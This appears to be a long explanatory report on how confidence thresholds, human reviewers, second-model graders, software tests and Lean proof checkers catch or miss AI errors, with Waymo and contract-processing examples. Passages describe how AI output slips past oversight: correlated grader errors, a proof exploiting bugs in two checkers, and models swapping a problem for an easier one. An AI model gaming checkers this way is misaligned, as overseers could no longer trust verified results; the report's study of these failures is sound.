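This is a small study by one author, and most of the tasks used synthetic documents. The confidence scores may also be less useful than the fall from 100% to 49% suggests. They separated right from wrong answers only weakly, averaging 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four models extracted every fund term correctly, so any cut-off was safe for that task. A company could release that whole category without using confidence scores, once it had checked enough examples.

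### People must be better on the cases they receive

Sending cases to people improves accuracy only if they do better than the AI on those cases, regardless of who is better overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI and online participants check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, while a majority vote of about five people was right on 80.6%.

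The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, the researchers used the people's verdict instead. They did this for 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain equals the share of sentences handed over multiplied by the 10.8-point difference in accuracy on them, or about 1.6 percentage points. It is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences.

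The people did better still when they could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found but not its verdict, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as they gained practice, so a company would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested the approach on a wider range of tasks, including graduate-level science questions, long documents and deception detection. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of 952 questions, and people were right on 49.9%. The best rule for handing questions to people reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

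On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people were right only 28.4% of the time. These were mostly questions that everyone found hard. People correctly answered 8.9% of all questions that the AI got wrong, so sending those questions to people could have raised accuracy more, but the AI's confidence was not a good enough guide to which ones they were. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

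A company can test this condition before it starts. The people who will handle escalated cases work through a sample of those its cut-off would escalate, and the company checks their answers against reference answers. If the clerks correct the AI's answers instead of starting from scratch, the earlier break-even rule applies to that sample.

### Confident errors never reach a person

When the AI gives a wrong figure a high score, the figure goes straight into the database, so even a perfect clerk can't correct it. If the company in the first table releases 600 figures unreviewed, the clerk never sees 12 of the AI's 100 errors, so the process can catch at most 88% of them.

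Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on a small set of 41 questions about a folder of finance documents that also contained a lot of irrelevant material. The models answered between 67.5% and 80.5% correctly, and Sánchez reports that their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. In a separate chart-reading quiz, Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8 and its accuracy was 84.3%, while Fable 5's confidence averaged 89.3 and its accuracy was 97.1%. A company that used the same confidence cut-off for both models would probably release more unreviewed answers from the less accurate one.

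Other tests also found stated confidence unreliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between the confidence that models gave to their right and wrong answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best at stating its confidence, and that newer models were not always better at it than older ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to identify a teenager's writing. For three of the six models, higher confidence went with more errors, so sending only the low-confidence answers to people would have left the more error-prone ones unreviewed. That task is narrow and unusual, but a company can't know in advance whether its own task is similar.

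How an organisation sets up the AI also affects which errors reach a reviewer. In the experiment with parliamentary questions, Yorke flagged every answer that scored below 0.99. The table compares the default set-up with one in which the model reasoned before answering.

| Set-up | Flagged for review | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
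| Reasoning first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

The default set-up would have released about a third of its errors, and the other set-up would have released nearly all of its errors. Part of this gap may come from how Yorke extracted the score, but an organisation could make the same mistake without noticing, since the two set-ups had almost the same overall accuracy. Nobody reviewed the flagged answers, so the experiment doesn't give a final error rate for either process.

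Yorke also tried using agreement as the signal, keeping only the questions that all eight set-ups answered the same way. That kept 76% of the questions, but the default set-up's answers still differed from the human label on 21% of those kept.

Yorke analysed 37 British and EU policy documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight, and some British guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. But they leave important choices about measures and cut-offs to providers and public bodies. Two public bodies could therefore both truthfully say that people review the uncertain outputs, even if one reviews 36% of its outputs and the other less than 1%.

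### What escalation does to reviewers

Escalation changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. A good confidence signal concentrates errors in their queue, which should help because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. But the queue also contains the hardest cases, so a catch rate measured on ordinary work may overestimate how many errors reviewers will catch. If the clerk catches only 60% of the errors in the 400 escalated contracts instead of 80%, the final error rate rises from 3.3% to 5.0%.

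*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists what a company should measure about its reviewers, including how long they take, how often they accept wrong outputs or change correct ones, how often they agree with one another, and how many cases they leave unresolved.

The review queue can also contain a disproportionate share of rare cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. The rarer of two classes made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods escalated about 10% of all images, they escalated between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class.

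The researchers then had 226 people classify 150 pictures of galaxies that an AI had escalated. Participants whose pictures were mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than participants with a more balanced mix. They probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves when they kept giving the same answer. Similarly, a clerk whose queue is almost all contracts with penalty clauses might start to clear some of them wrongly. The participants weren't experts, and the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. Still, the experiment contradicts a common assumption in research on deferral that people's accuracy stays the same whatever cases the system sends them.

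### When the inputs or the model change

A tested cut-off can stop working after a small change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), researchers set a cut-off to keep errors among answered questions below 10%. When they changed the prompt to make the model reason before answering, the error rate under the old cut-off was 20.3%. A new cut-off reduced the error rate to 6.7%. Setting it took only a few hundred labelled examples, but a company has to know that the old cut-off needs replacing.

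Changes in the incoming work are harder to control. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that sorts requests, some of which fell outside the topics it could handle. When these requests rose to 30% of the total, the accuracy of accepted outputs fell to 75.3%. Adjusting for the new mix restored it to 93.5%, but the system could then release only 45.5% of the outputs.

The hardest case is when the inputs look the same but the right answers change. For example, a court ruling might change what counts as a penalty clause. The AI would be as confident as before, and only newly labelled contracts would reveal the problem. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 monitoring checks detected a small change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

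*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cut-off that moves whenever a reviewer finds an error. A person checks every output below the cut-off and a small random share of those above it. An error found above the cut-off raises it a lot, because it represents many errors that nobody saw. An error found below the cut-off lowers it slightly. If the company spot-checks 5% of the outputs above the cut-off and is willing to let 10% of the AI's errors escape review, one error found in the spot checks raises the cut-off as much as 170 errors found below it would lower it.

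In the long run, the share of the AI's errors that get released settles at the chosen level, however the inputs change. If the confidence signal is poor, the company has to check more outputs. The proof assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they see, and the share can take a long time to settle. With 5% spot checks and a step size of 0.05, it could in theory still be off by 40 percentage points after 100 AI errors and by one point after 4,000, which an AI that is 99% accurate makes in about 400,000 items. In Gibbs and colleagues' experiments, the share usually stayed close to the target. They also offer a version that limits released errors as a share of all items and exceeds that limit by at most one point after 4,000 items.

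## Checking AI output with a second system

A person's time is the most expensive part of most hybrid processes, so many organisations use another computer system to check the AI's output. The company with the 1,000 contracts could have the same model recheck its output, use a different model, run software tests, or, for a few tasks, use a sound checker. These options are listed roughly from most to least likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

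### Asking the same model again

The cheapest check is to ask a model the same question many times and keep its most common answer. This removes random errors but not mistakes that the model makes nearly every time. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small, older model, Llama-3-8B, answered 128 competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

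A model can also review finished work, though GPT-4 lowered its own score this way in the experiment that Reitich reworked. Starting a new conversation might help, because the model then sees only the work and not how it produced it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each. Its reviews scored 28.6% on F1 in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second round of review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than review in a new conversation.

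### Asking a different model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

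*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, using a measure that corrects for chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The basic score is the fraction of the distance from 82% to 100% that the actual figure covers, so 91% would score 0.5. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Both studies used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of how much the errors of today's models overlap, but the trend is a reason to expect more overlap.

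The overlap also appears in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes everyone err in the same direction.

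Suppose the company has two models answer the same multiple-choice question about each of its 1,000 contracts, and sends a contract to the clerk whenever they disagree. Each model gets 100 contracts wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 contracts and would give the same wrong answer on about three, so the clerk would see about 97 of the first model's 100 errors. But if both are wrong on 40 contracts and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, 24 errors go through unseen. If the models had to extract the contract's value instead, there would be far more possible wrong answers, so they would rarely give the same one by chance. They would still both report the old price if they both overlooked the amendment on page 60.

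Shared errors also distort the scores when one model grades another. A grader that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller model from its own family right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. A company that measures its AI's accuracy with another AI therefore needs to check a sample of the grades against reference answers from people.

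Adding more AI graders may not help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI graders on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third of which were accepted by at least six of the graders. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The final results hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, where most graders rejected most wrong answers, nine verdicts raised the share of tasks with a right final answer by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. A majority vote reinforces the verdict most graders already give, so it increases errors where most of them accept the same wrong answer.

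### Does a second model find different errors?

Song also tested whether a different model is a better second reviewer than the same model. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently, so the errors they missed still overlapped somewhat.

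The 14-point gap is less informative than it looks. GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A program decided whether a reviewer's comment matched a planted error, partly by looking for shared keywords, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, so Song could not verify them. Both headline figures come from the top of their ranges. With other combinations of the three runs, the mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors and the Claude pairs as few as 30%.

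The results better support a more modest conclusion, that a weak second model adds little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from Google, scored 24.0%, below Claude's own reviews in a new conversation. All the reviewers also made many comments that matched no planted error, about seven in ten for both Claude and GPT-5.4. Some of these may have pointed to other real defects, but a clerk would have to read them all to find out. If a program applied the comments automatically, the unfounded ones would become false overrides.

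### Programs that vote

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. If the programs fail independently, the vote almost never fails. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately do fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran each version on a million random cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

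In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They asked for 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed 200 random tests. On a million further cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. They then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

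Both results matter for using several AI systems as a safeguard. Because programs can fail on the same cases, an organisation can't work out the reliability of a vote by multiplying failure rates. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure in a million cases instead of 131. Dependent programs can still be worth combining, though, because two programs can outvote a third that has a fault they don't share.

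A single mistake caused 419 of the 429 coincident failures. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI systems calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is often enough, for example when the points lie nearly in a line. The published averages imply that about 18 of the 48 programs contain this mistake. When a group includes two or more of those programs, their wrong answer wins the vote and the group fails on all 419 cases. This happened in roughly 31% of groups, while 68% had no failures. Changing the model or the programming language did not remove the mistake, which appeared in all three languages.

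Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting would have helped much less without the bad program. This protection is still valuable because an organisation usually doesn't know in advance which of its systems is the bad one. Having three AI systems read each contract would similarly protect the company from one that misreads currencies, but not from an amendment that two of them overlook.

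A few failures occurred because the specification was unclear about how to measure an angle, and some programs used a method that gave a different answer in very close cases. If the instructions can be read two ways, a vote among the programs can't determine which reading the customer intended.

### What software tests miss

A software test runs a program on an input and compares the result with the known correct one. Because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment of the program, it is harder to fool than an AI grader. But tests reveal only the faults that their inputs trigger. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a program that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

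Rare faults get through even if the test cases are random. All of the programs with the circle mistake had passed 200 tests before Ron and colleagues accepted them. A fault that affects 419 cases in a million will get through 200 random tests about 92% of the time, and even the program with 10,469 failures had a 12% chance of passing. Tests aimed at difficult cases, such as three points nearly in a line, would have found the mistake much sooner.

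How often tests miss errors also has to be measured again when the model changes. Iyengar found that, on a set of small programming tasks, 1.5% of an old, weak model's wrong solutions passed the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more subtle. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, and found that it was higher for weaker models. Both findings can be true because a strong model makes so few mistakes to begin with. If the weak model got 10% of its programs right and the strong one 90%, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's.

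### Retries with an imperfect checker

A company with an automatic checker can have the AI try again whenever an answer fails. Retrying is a poor way to make up for a weak AI if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, because each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The company has 500 easy tasks, which the AI gets right on 70% of tries, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right on 10% of tries. For each task, the company releases the first answer that passes.

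| Tries allowed | Answers released | Right | Wrong | Share of released answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 380 | 120 | 76% |
| 2 | 699 | 506 | 193 | 72% |
| 3 | 799 | 556 | 243 | 70% |
| 5 | 899 | 596 | 303 | 66% |
| 10 | 980 | 624 | 356 | 64% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 631 | 369 | 63% |

The checker is exactly as good on the tenth try as on the first, but the tasks have changed. Most of the easy ones pass early, so later tries are mostly attempts at hard tasks, where the AI produces many wrong answers for the checker to accept. If the AI is right with probability p on each try, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, then

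share of accepted answers that are right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·w)

This gives 92% for the easy tasks and 35% for the hard ones. With unlimited tries, every task ends with an accepted answer, so the overall figure is the average of the two, about 63%. The formula does not include the number of tries, so only a better AI or a better checker can raise the share for a given task, and more computing cannot.

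Retries increase the number of right answers, from 380 to 631 in this example, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The third try adds about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the fourth adds 25 right and 35 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the company should stop after three tries. If it does twice as much harm, the company should stop after one. If it does four times as much, the company shouldn't release even the first answers that pass.

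Stroebl and colleagues made this argument and tested it on programming tasks. They had each model write 200 programs per task, used a small set of tests as the checker and judged the results with a much larger set. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Results got worse at quite different rates across models, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

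Later work has mostly refined this argument. Iyengar extended the formula to several models with shared errors, and showed how a company can use a small labelled pilot to choose the number of tries, the models and the amount of checking. On tasks not used in the pilot, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Treating errors as independent led to worse choices. For one pair of models, the predicted gain from using both was then 5 points, but the real gain was 1.6. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of picking the best of many answers still assume an accurate checker.

 

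Rejecting right answers does much less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the checker in the example accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 20%, 95% of the answers would be right even with unlimited tries. If it accepted no wrong answers but rejected half of the right ones, every released answer would be right, and a hard task would take about 20 tries on average instead of about 10. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) found a similar asymmetry when studying how to divide a limited number of tries among many tasks. The gain from dividing them well remained when the checker rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

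Bae also found that many published methods give the most tries to the hardest tasks, although another try helps most on tasks of medium difficulty. A company whose clerks can do rejected tasks by hand has a further reason to give up early on hard ones. If it allows one try and the clerks do the 500 rejected tasks with a 2% error rate, the whole process makes 130 errors (120 in the released AI output and 10 by the clerks). With unlimited tries and no clerks, it makes 369.

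### Sound checkers and machine-checked mathematics

Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the exception to their argument. In a language such as Lean, a proof spells out every step in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. A wrong step fails the check, however convincing it looks. An AI that is wrong most of the time can therefore still be used to write proofs, because its failed attempts only use up time and computing.

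In 2026 this combination produced more proofs than people could realistically have checked by reading. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents from the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code. Many theorems in the Stacks Project build on earlier ones, so the agents also had to preserve those connections.

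Anthropic had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, its agents worked for eleven days and produced 13 million lines, after several earlier attempts had failed. People occasionally commented on priorities, but Anthropic says the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. The reliability of the result does not depend on those checks, because a false intermediate statement could not have passed the kernel and an irrelevant one would not have helped prove the theorem.

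### The gap between statement and intention

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because they have no negatives. Someone who overlooks this can write a statement about differences that looks right but means something else, and the AI may then prove it correctly.

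The risk is greater when the AI also writes the statement to be proved. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that a model may replace the original problem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are the same. Axiom's tool itself translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A person who knows the subject therefore has to compare the translation with the original problem.

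For Fermat's Last Theorem, that comparison takes a mathematician a few minutes. It takes much longer when the statement depends on many definitions, since a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. For example, the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of mathematical structure, so a formal statement of it needs a definition of every group on the list. According to EMS Magazine (2026), the original proof took up 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages. Mathematicians were still discovering new groups while they worked on it, so for much of that time they couldn't have stated the full theorem. Still, reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading a proof of that length.

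The same gap exists in the contract example. If the AI misreads an instalment, the program that adds them up will still confirm the total, so the clerk can skip the arithmetic but should compare the instalments with the contract. Sound checking also works for some administrative rules. Mehta mentions researchers in France who used formal methods to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Sound checking is much harder to apply to questions such as whether a clause counts as a penalty, because someone would first have to define a penalty precisely enough for a program to check.

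### Bugs in the checker itself

A sound checker is still software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the proof passed both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda, although it was wrong. Lean's kernel had a bug, which Lean (2026) has since fixed. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar had written the proof to exploit both.

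Two independent checkers therefore offer less protection against an author looking for something both will accept. Kumar did this deliberately, but an AI that keeps trying until a proof passes might find such a weakness without anyone intending it. The display around the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made Lean mark an obviously meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The developers have fixed this bug too.

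So far, review has caught the best-known case. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that everyone who examined Kumar's proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was cheating. The post still predicts that within a year a false machine-checked proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny, and its author has bet on it with someone who disagrees.

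## Designing the work so that errors are rarer, easier to see and reversible

An AI that misses a standard on one kind of work may meet it on another, so an organisation can sometimes reach its target by limiting the AI to work it does well enough, without a better AI or another check. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on one freeway, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a different freeway. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the ban did not cover ordinary streets, where Waymo said it would keep offering rides.

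### Narrowing the inputs

Suppose that 700 of the company's 1,000 contracts follow a standard template, and that the AI gets 98% of the values right in these but only 71% in the other 300, which makes 90% overall. The company can have the clerk enter the values from those 300 contracts by hand instead. As in the earlier cost example, manual entry takes 6 minutes per contract and leaves 2% of the values wrong, while checking an AI value takes 2 minutes.

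| Arrangement | Errors left | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads all 1,000, clerk checks every figure | 29 | 42 hours |
| AI reads the 700 standard contracts unchecked, clerk does the other 300 by hand | 20 | 30 hours |
| The same, but the clerk also checks the AI's 700 figures | 16 | 55 hours |

With the same AI and the same clerk, the second arrangement leaves fewer errors and takes less time than the first. The reduction in errors depends on how well the clerk handles unusual contracts. If these are hard for people too, and the clerk gets 5% of them wrong, the second arrangement leaves 29 errors, the same as the first. Unlike a confidence signal, sorting by template still works when the AI is confident and wrong.

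Makers of driverless cars call such limits an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they intend a car to drive. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the manufacturer declares these conditions in its application, and the California DMV issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs new approval before it expands the area. The commission, which regulates passenger services, approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023. It added parts of Los Angeles in March 2024, San José in May 2025 and more of Northern and Southern California in August 2026.

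A safety record may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. But Waymo's benchmark is human crash rates on surface streets, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is therefore strong evidence about safety on those streets but provides little evidence about safety on freeways.

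Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. A map shows where the freeways are, but a car has to detect a flood or a construction site itself. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and kept going. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company narrowed its operating conditions the same day to exclude more situations where a fast road might be flooded. The next month, Waymo had to pause service in Atlanta after its cars ran into floodwater there.

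The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls adapting surroundings to machines "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is a closed box with racks, which lets it wash plates without recognising them. Factories create larger envelopes by arranging halls around their robots. Floridi argued that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, and that nobody had produced real machine intelligence. AI has improved enormously since then and can handle much messier inputs, so the envelope can now be looser, though the freeway ban suggests that cars still need one.

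In an office, the envelope is often a form. If suppliers enter the price, the currency and the dates in separate fields, the AI no longer has to find them in 60 pages of text, and software can reject an impossible date immediately. A box for "other terms" would still allow difficult cases, so the company might send every contract with text in that box to the clerk. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* that an envelope lets an organisation use a high-performing AI model and keep control of it even when nobody can explain how the model works.

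### Showing how the AI reached its result

A clerk can spot a misread figure more easily if the AI attaches the passage it came from. This helps much less when the AI has overlooked something, such as an amendment on page 60 of a contract. To catch omissions, a company could have the AI list every amendment it found, so that the clerk can compare the list with the contract's table of contents.

When an AI agent carries out a whole task, the final output may not reveal what went wrong along the way. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps reviewers to see the steps. Their software turns the record of an agent's finished work into a diagram, with a box for each step that reviewers can open to see what went in and what came out. The 20 participants, all regular users of AI agents, each reviewed two or three tasks, some with the diagram and others with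 only the instructions, a progress list and the output. In 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, they correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

| What went wrong | Correct without the diagram | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took an invented place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The instructions swapped the news articles to post and those to file | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
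| The instructions left out one of three lists of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the shape of the process. One participant noticed that the third branch, for the third list, was missing. The diagram helped least with the invented place, because the steps looked normal and only their content was wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend linking each step to the exact data it used and produced.

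Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant approved the CV screening because there had been three CVs and the output had three rows. Participants who looked at both the output and the diagram, without comparing them, were right in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who also cross-checked, for example by comparing the instructions with the output or by rerunning a step, were right in 11 of 13. Those who cross-checked without the diagram were right in 6 of 10.

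With so few sessions, the true rate behind 11 out of 13 could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some people contributed more than one session. The participants also chose their own way of checking. Careful people may cross-check more and also find more errors, in which case telling a careless person to cross-check would help less. A bigger problem is that every task contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The study therefore measured something close to a catch rate and did not measure false overrides. If a diagram makes reviewers more suspicious of everything, it could lower overall accuracy when the AI is right 99% of the time. A company should test such a display on a mixture of right and wrong work before relying on it.

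### Stopping when something looks wrong

Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the car company, invented a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Toyota still uses the principle, which it calls jidoka. A machine that detects an abnormality stops and lights a lamp, so nobody has to stand and watch it. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that every worker may also stop the line with a cord. Work resumes only when someone has solved the problem.

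If errors have a common cause, stopping the AI to repair that cause works better than correcting the errors one by one. Suppose an update makes the AI misread the currency in 5% of contracts, and the clerk catches 80% of these errors. If the clerk only corrects the errors caught, 10 of the 50 wrong currencies in 1,000 contracts get through. If the company instead stops the AI at the first error the clerk catches, it does so after 25 contracts on average. By then the clerk has missed about 0.25 errors on average, and can recheck all 25 contracts in under an hour.

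Toyota also uses error-proofing, or poka-yoke, for simple mistakes. It gives the example of a device, linked to an electric screwdriver, that turns on a red lamp if a screw is still loose. The office equivalent is a program that checks a total against the instalments, so that catching that one kind of error no longer depends on anyone's attention.

The difficulty is getting a machine to recognise the abnormality. A broken thread is easy to detect, but a fluent wrong answer may look like a correct one. Toyota's engineers first do a job by hand until they know what can go wrong, then build the detection into a machine. A company skips that stage if it gives a task to an AI before any of its staff have done it. Too many false stops would also cause trouble, as false alarms do in chemical plants.

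### Limiting the harm of the errors that remain

Some errors will still get through, and they do less harm if someone can undo them. An AI can write emails as drafts for a person to send, or the company can hold payments for two days before the money leaves. Suppose 29 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and that cancelling a payment during the hold costs $20 while recovering it afterwards costs $2,000. If the company pays at once, the errors cost $58,000. If it notifies suppliers two days ahead and they report half of the wrong payments in time, the errors cost about $29,000. Without the notice, the delay wouldn't help, because nobody would learn anything new during it.

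Steps that are easy to reverse don't need a delay. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent posted summaries to a chat channel and saved other articles in a spreadsheet. Anyone can delete a wrong row, but colleagues may read a wrong message before it is deleted. The company could therefore let the agent edit the spreadsheet freely and require approval only for the posts. This also fits how people tend to work. In research that Wu and colleagues cite, software developers rarely watched their agents live and mostly reviewed the work afterwards, which is safe only if they can still reverse it. Wu and colleagues also cite research which found that constant requests for approval interrupt the work, while a single check at the end lets errors build up.

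A cap on the value of what the AI may approve limits the harm of each error. Suppose 900 of 1,000 invoices average $200 and the other 100 average $20,000. If the AI may approve only invoices below $1,000, it can handle 90% of all invoices while controlling about 8% of the money. A dishonest supplier could split a large invoice into many small ones, so the company also needs a limit on the total the AI may approve per supplier.

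A staged roll-out limits how much damage a new system can do before anyone notices a fault. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before it may apply for commercial use. Each test phase must cover 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

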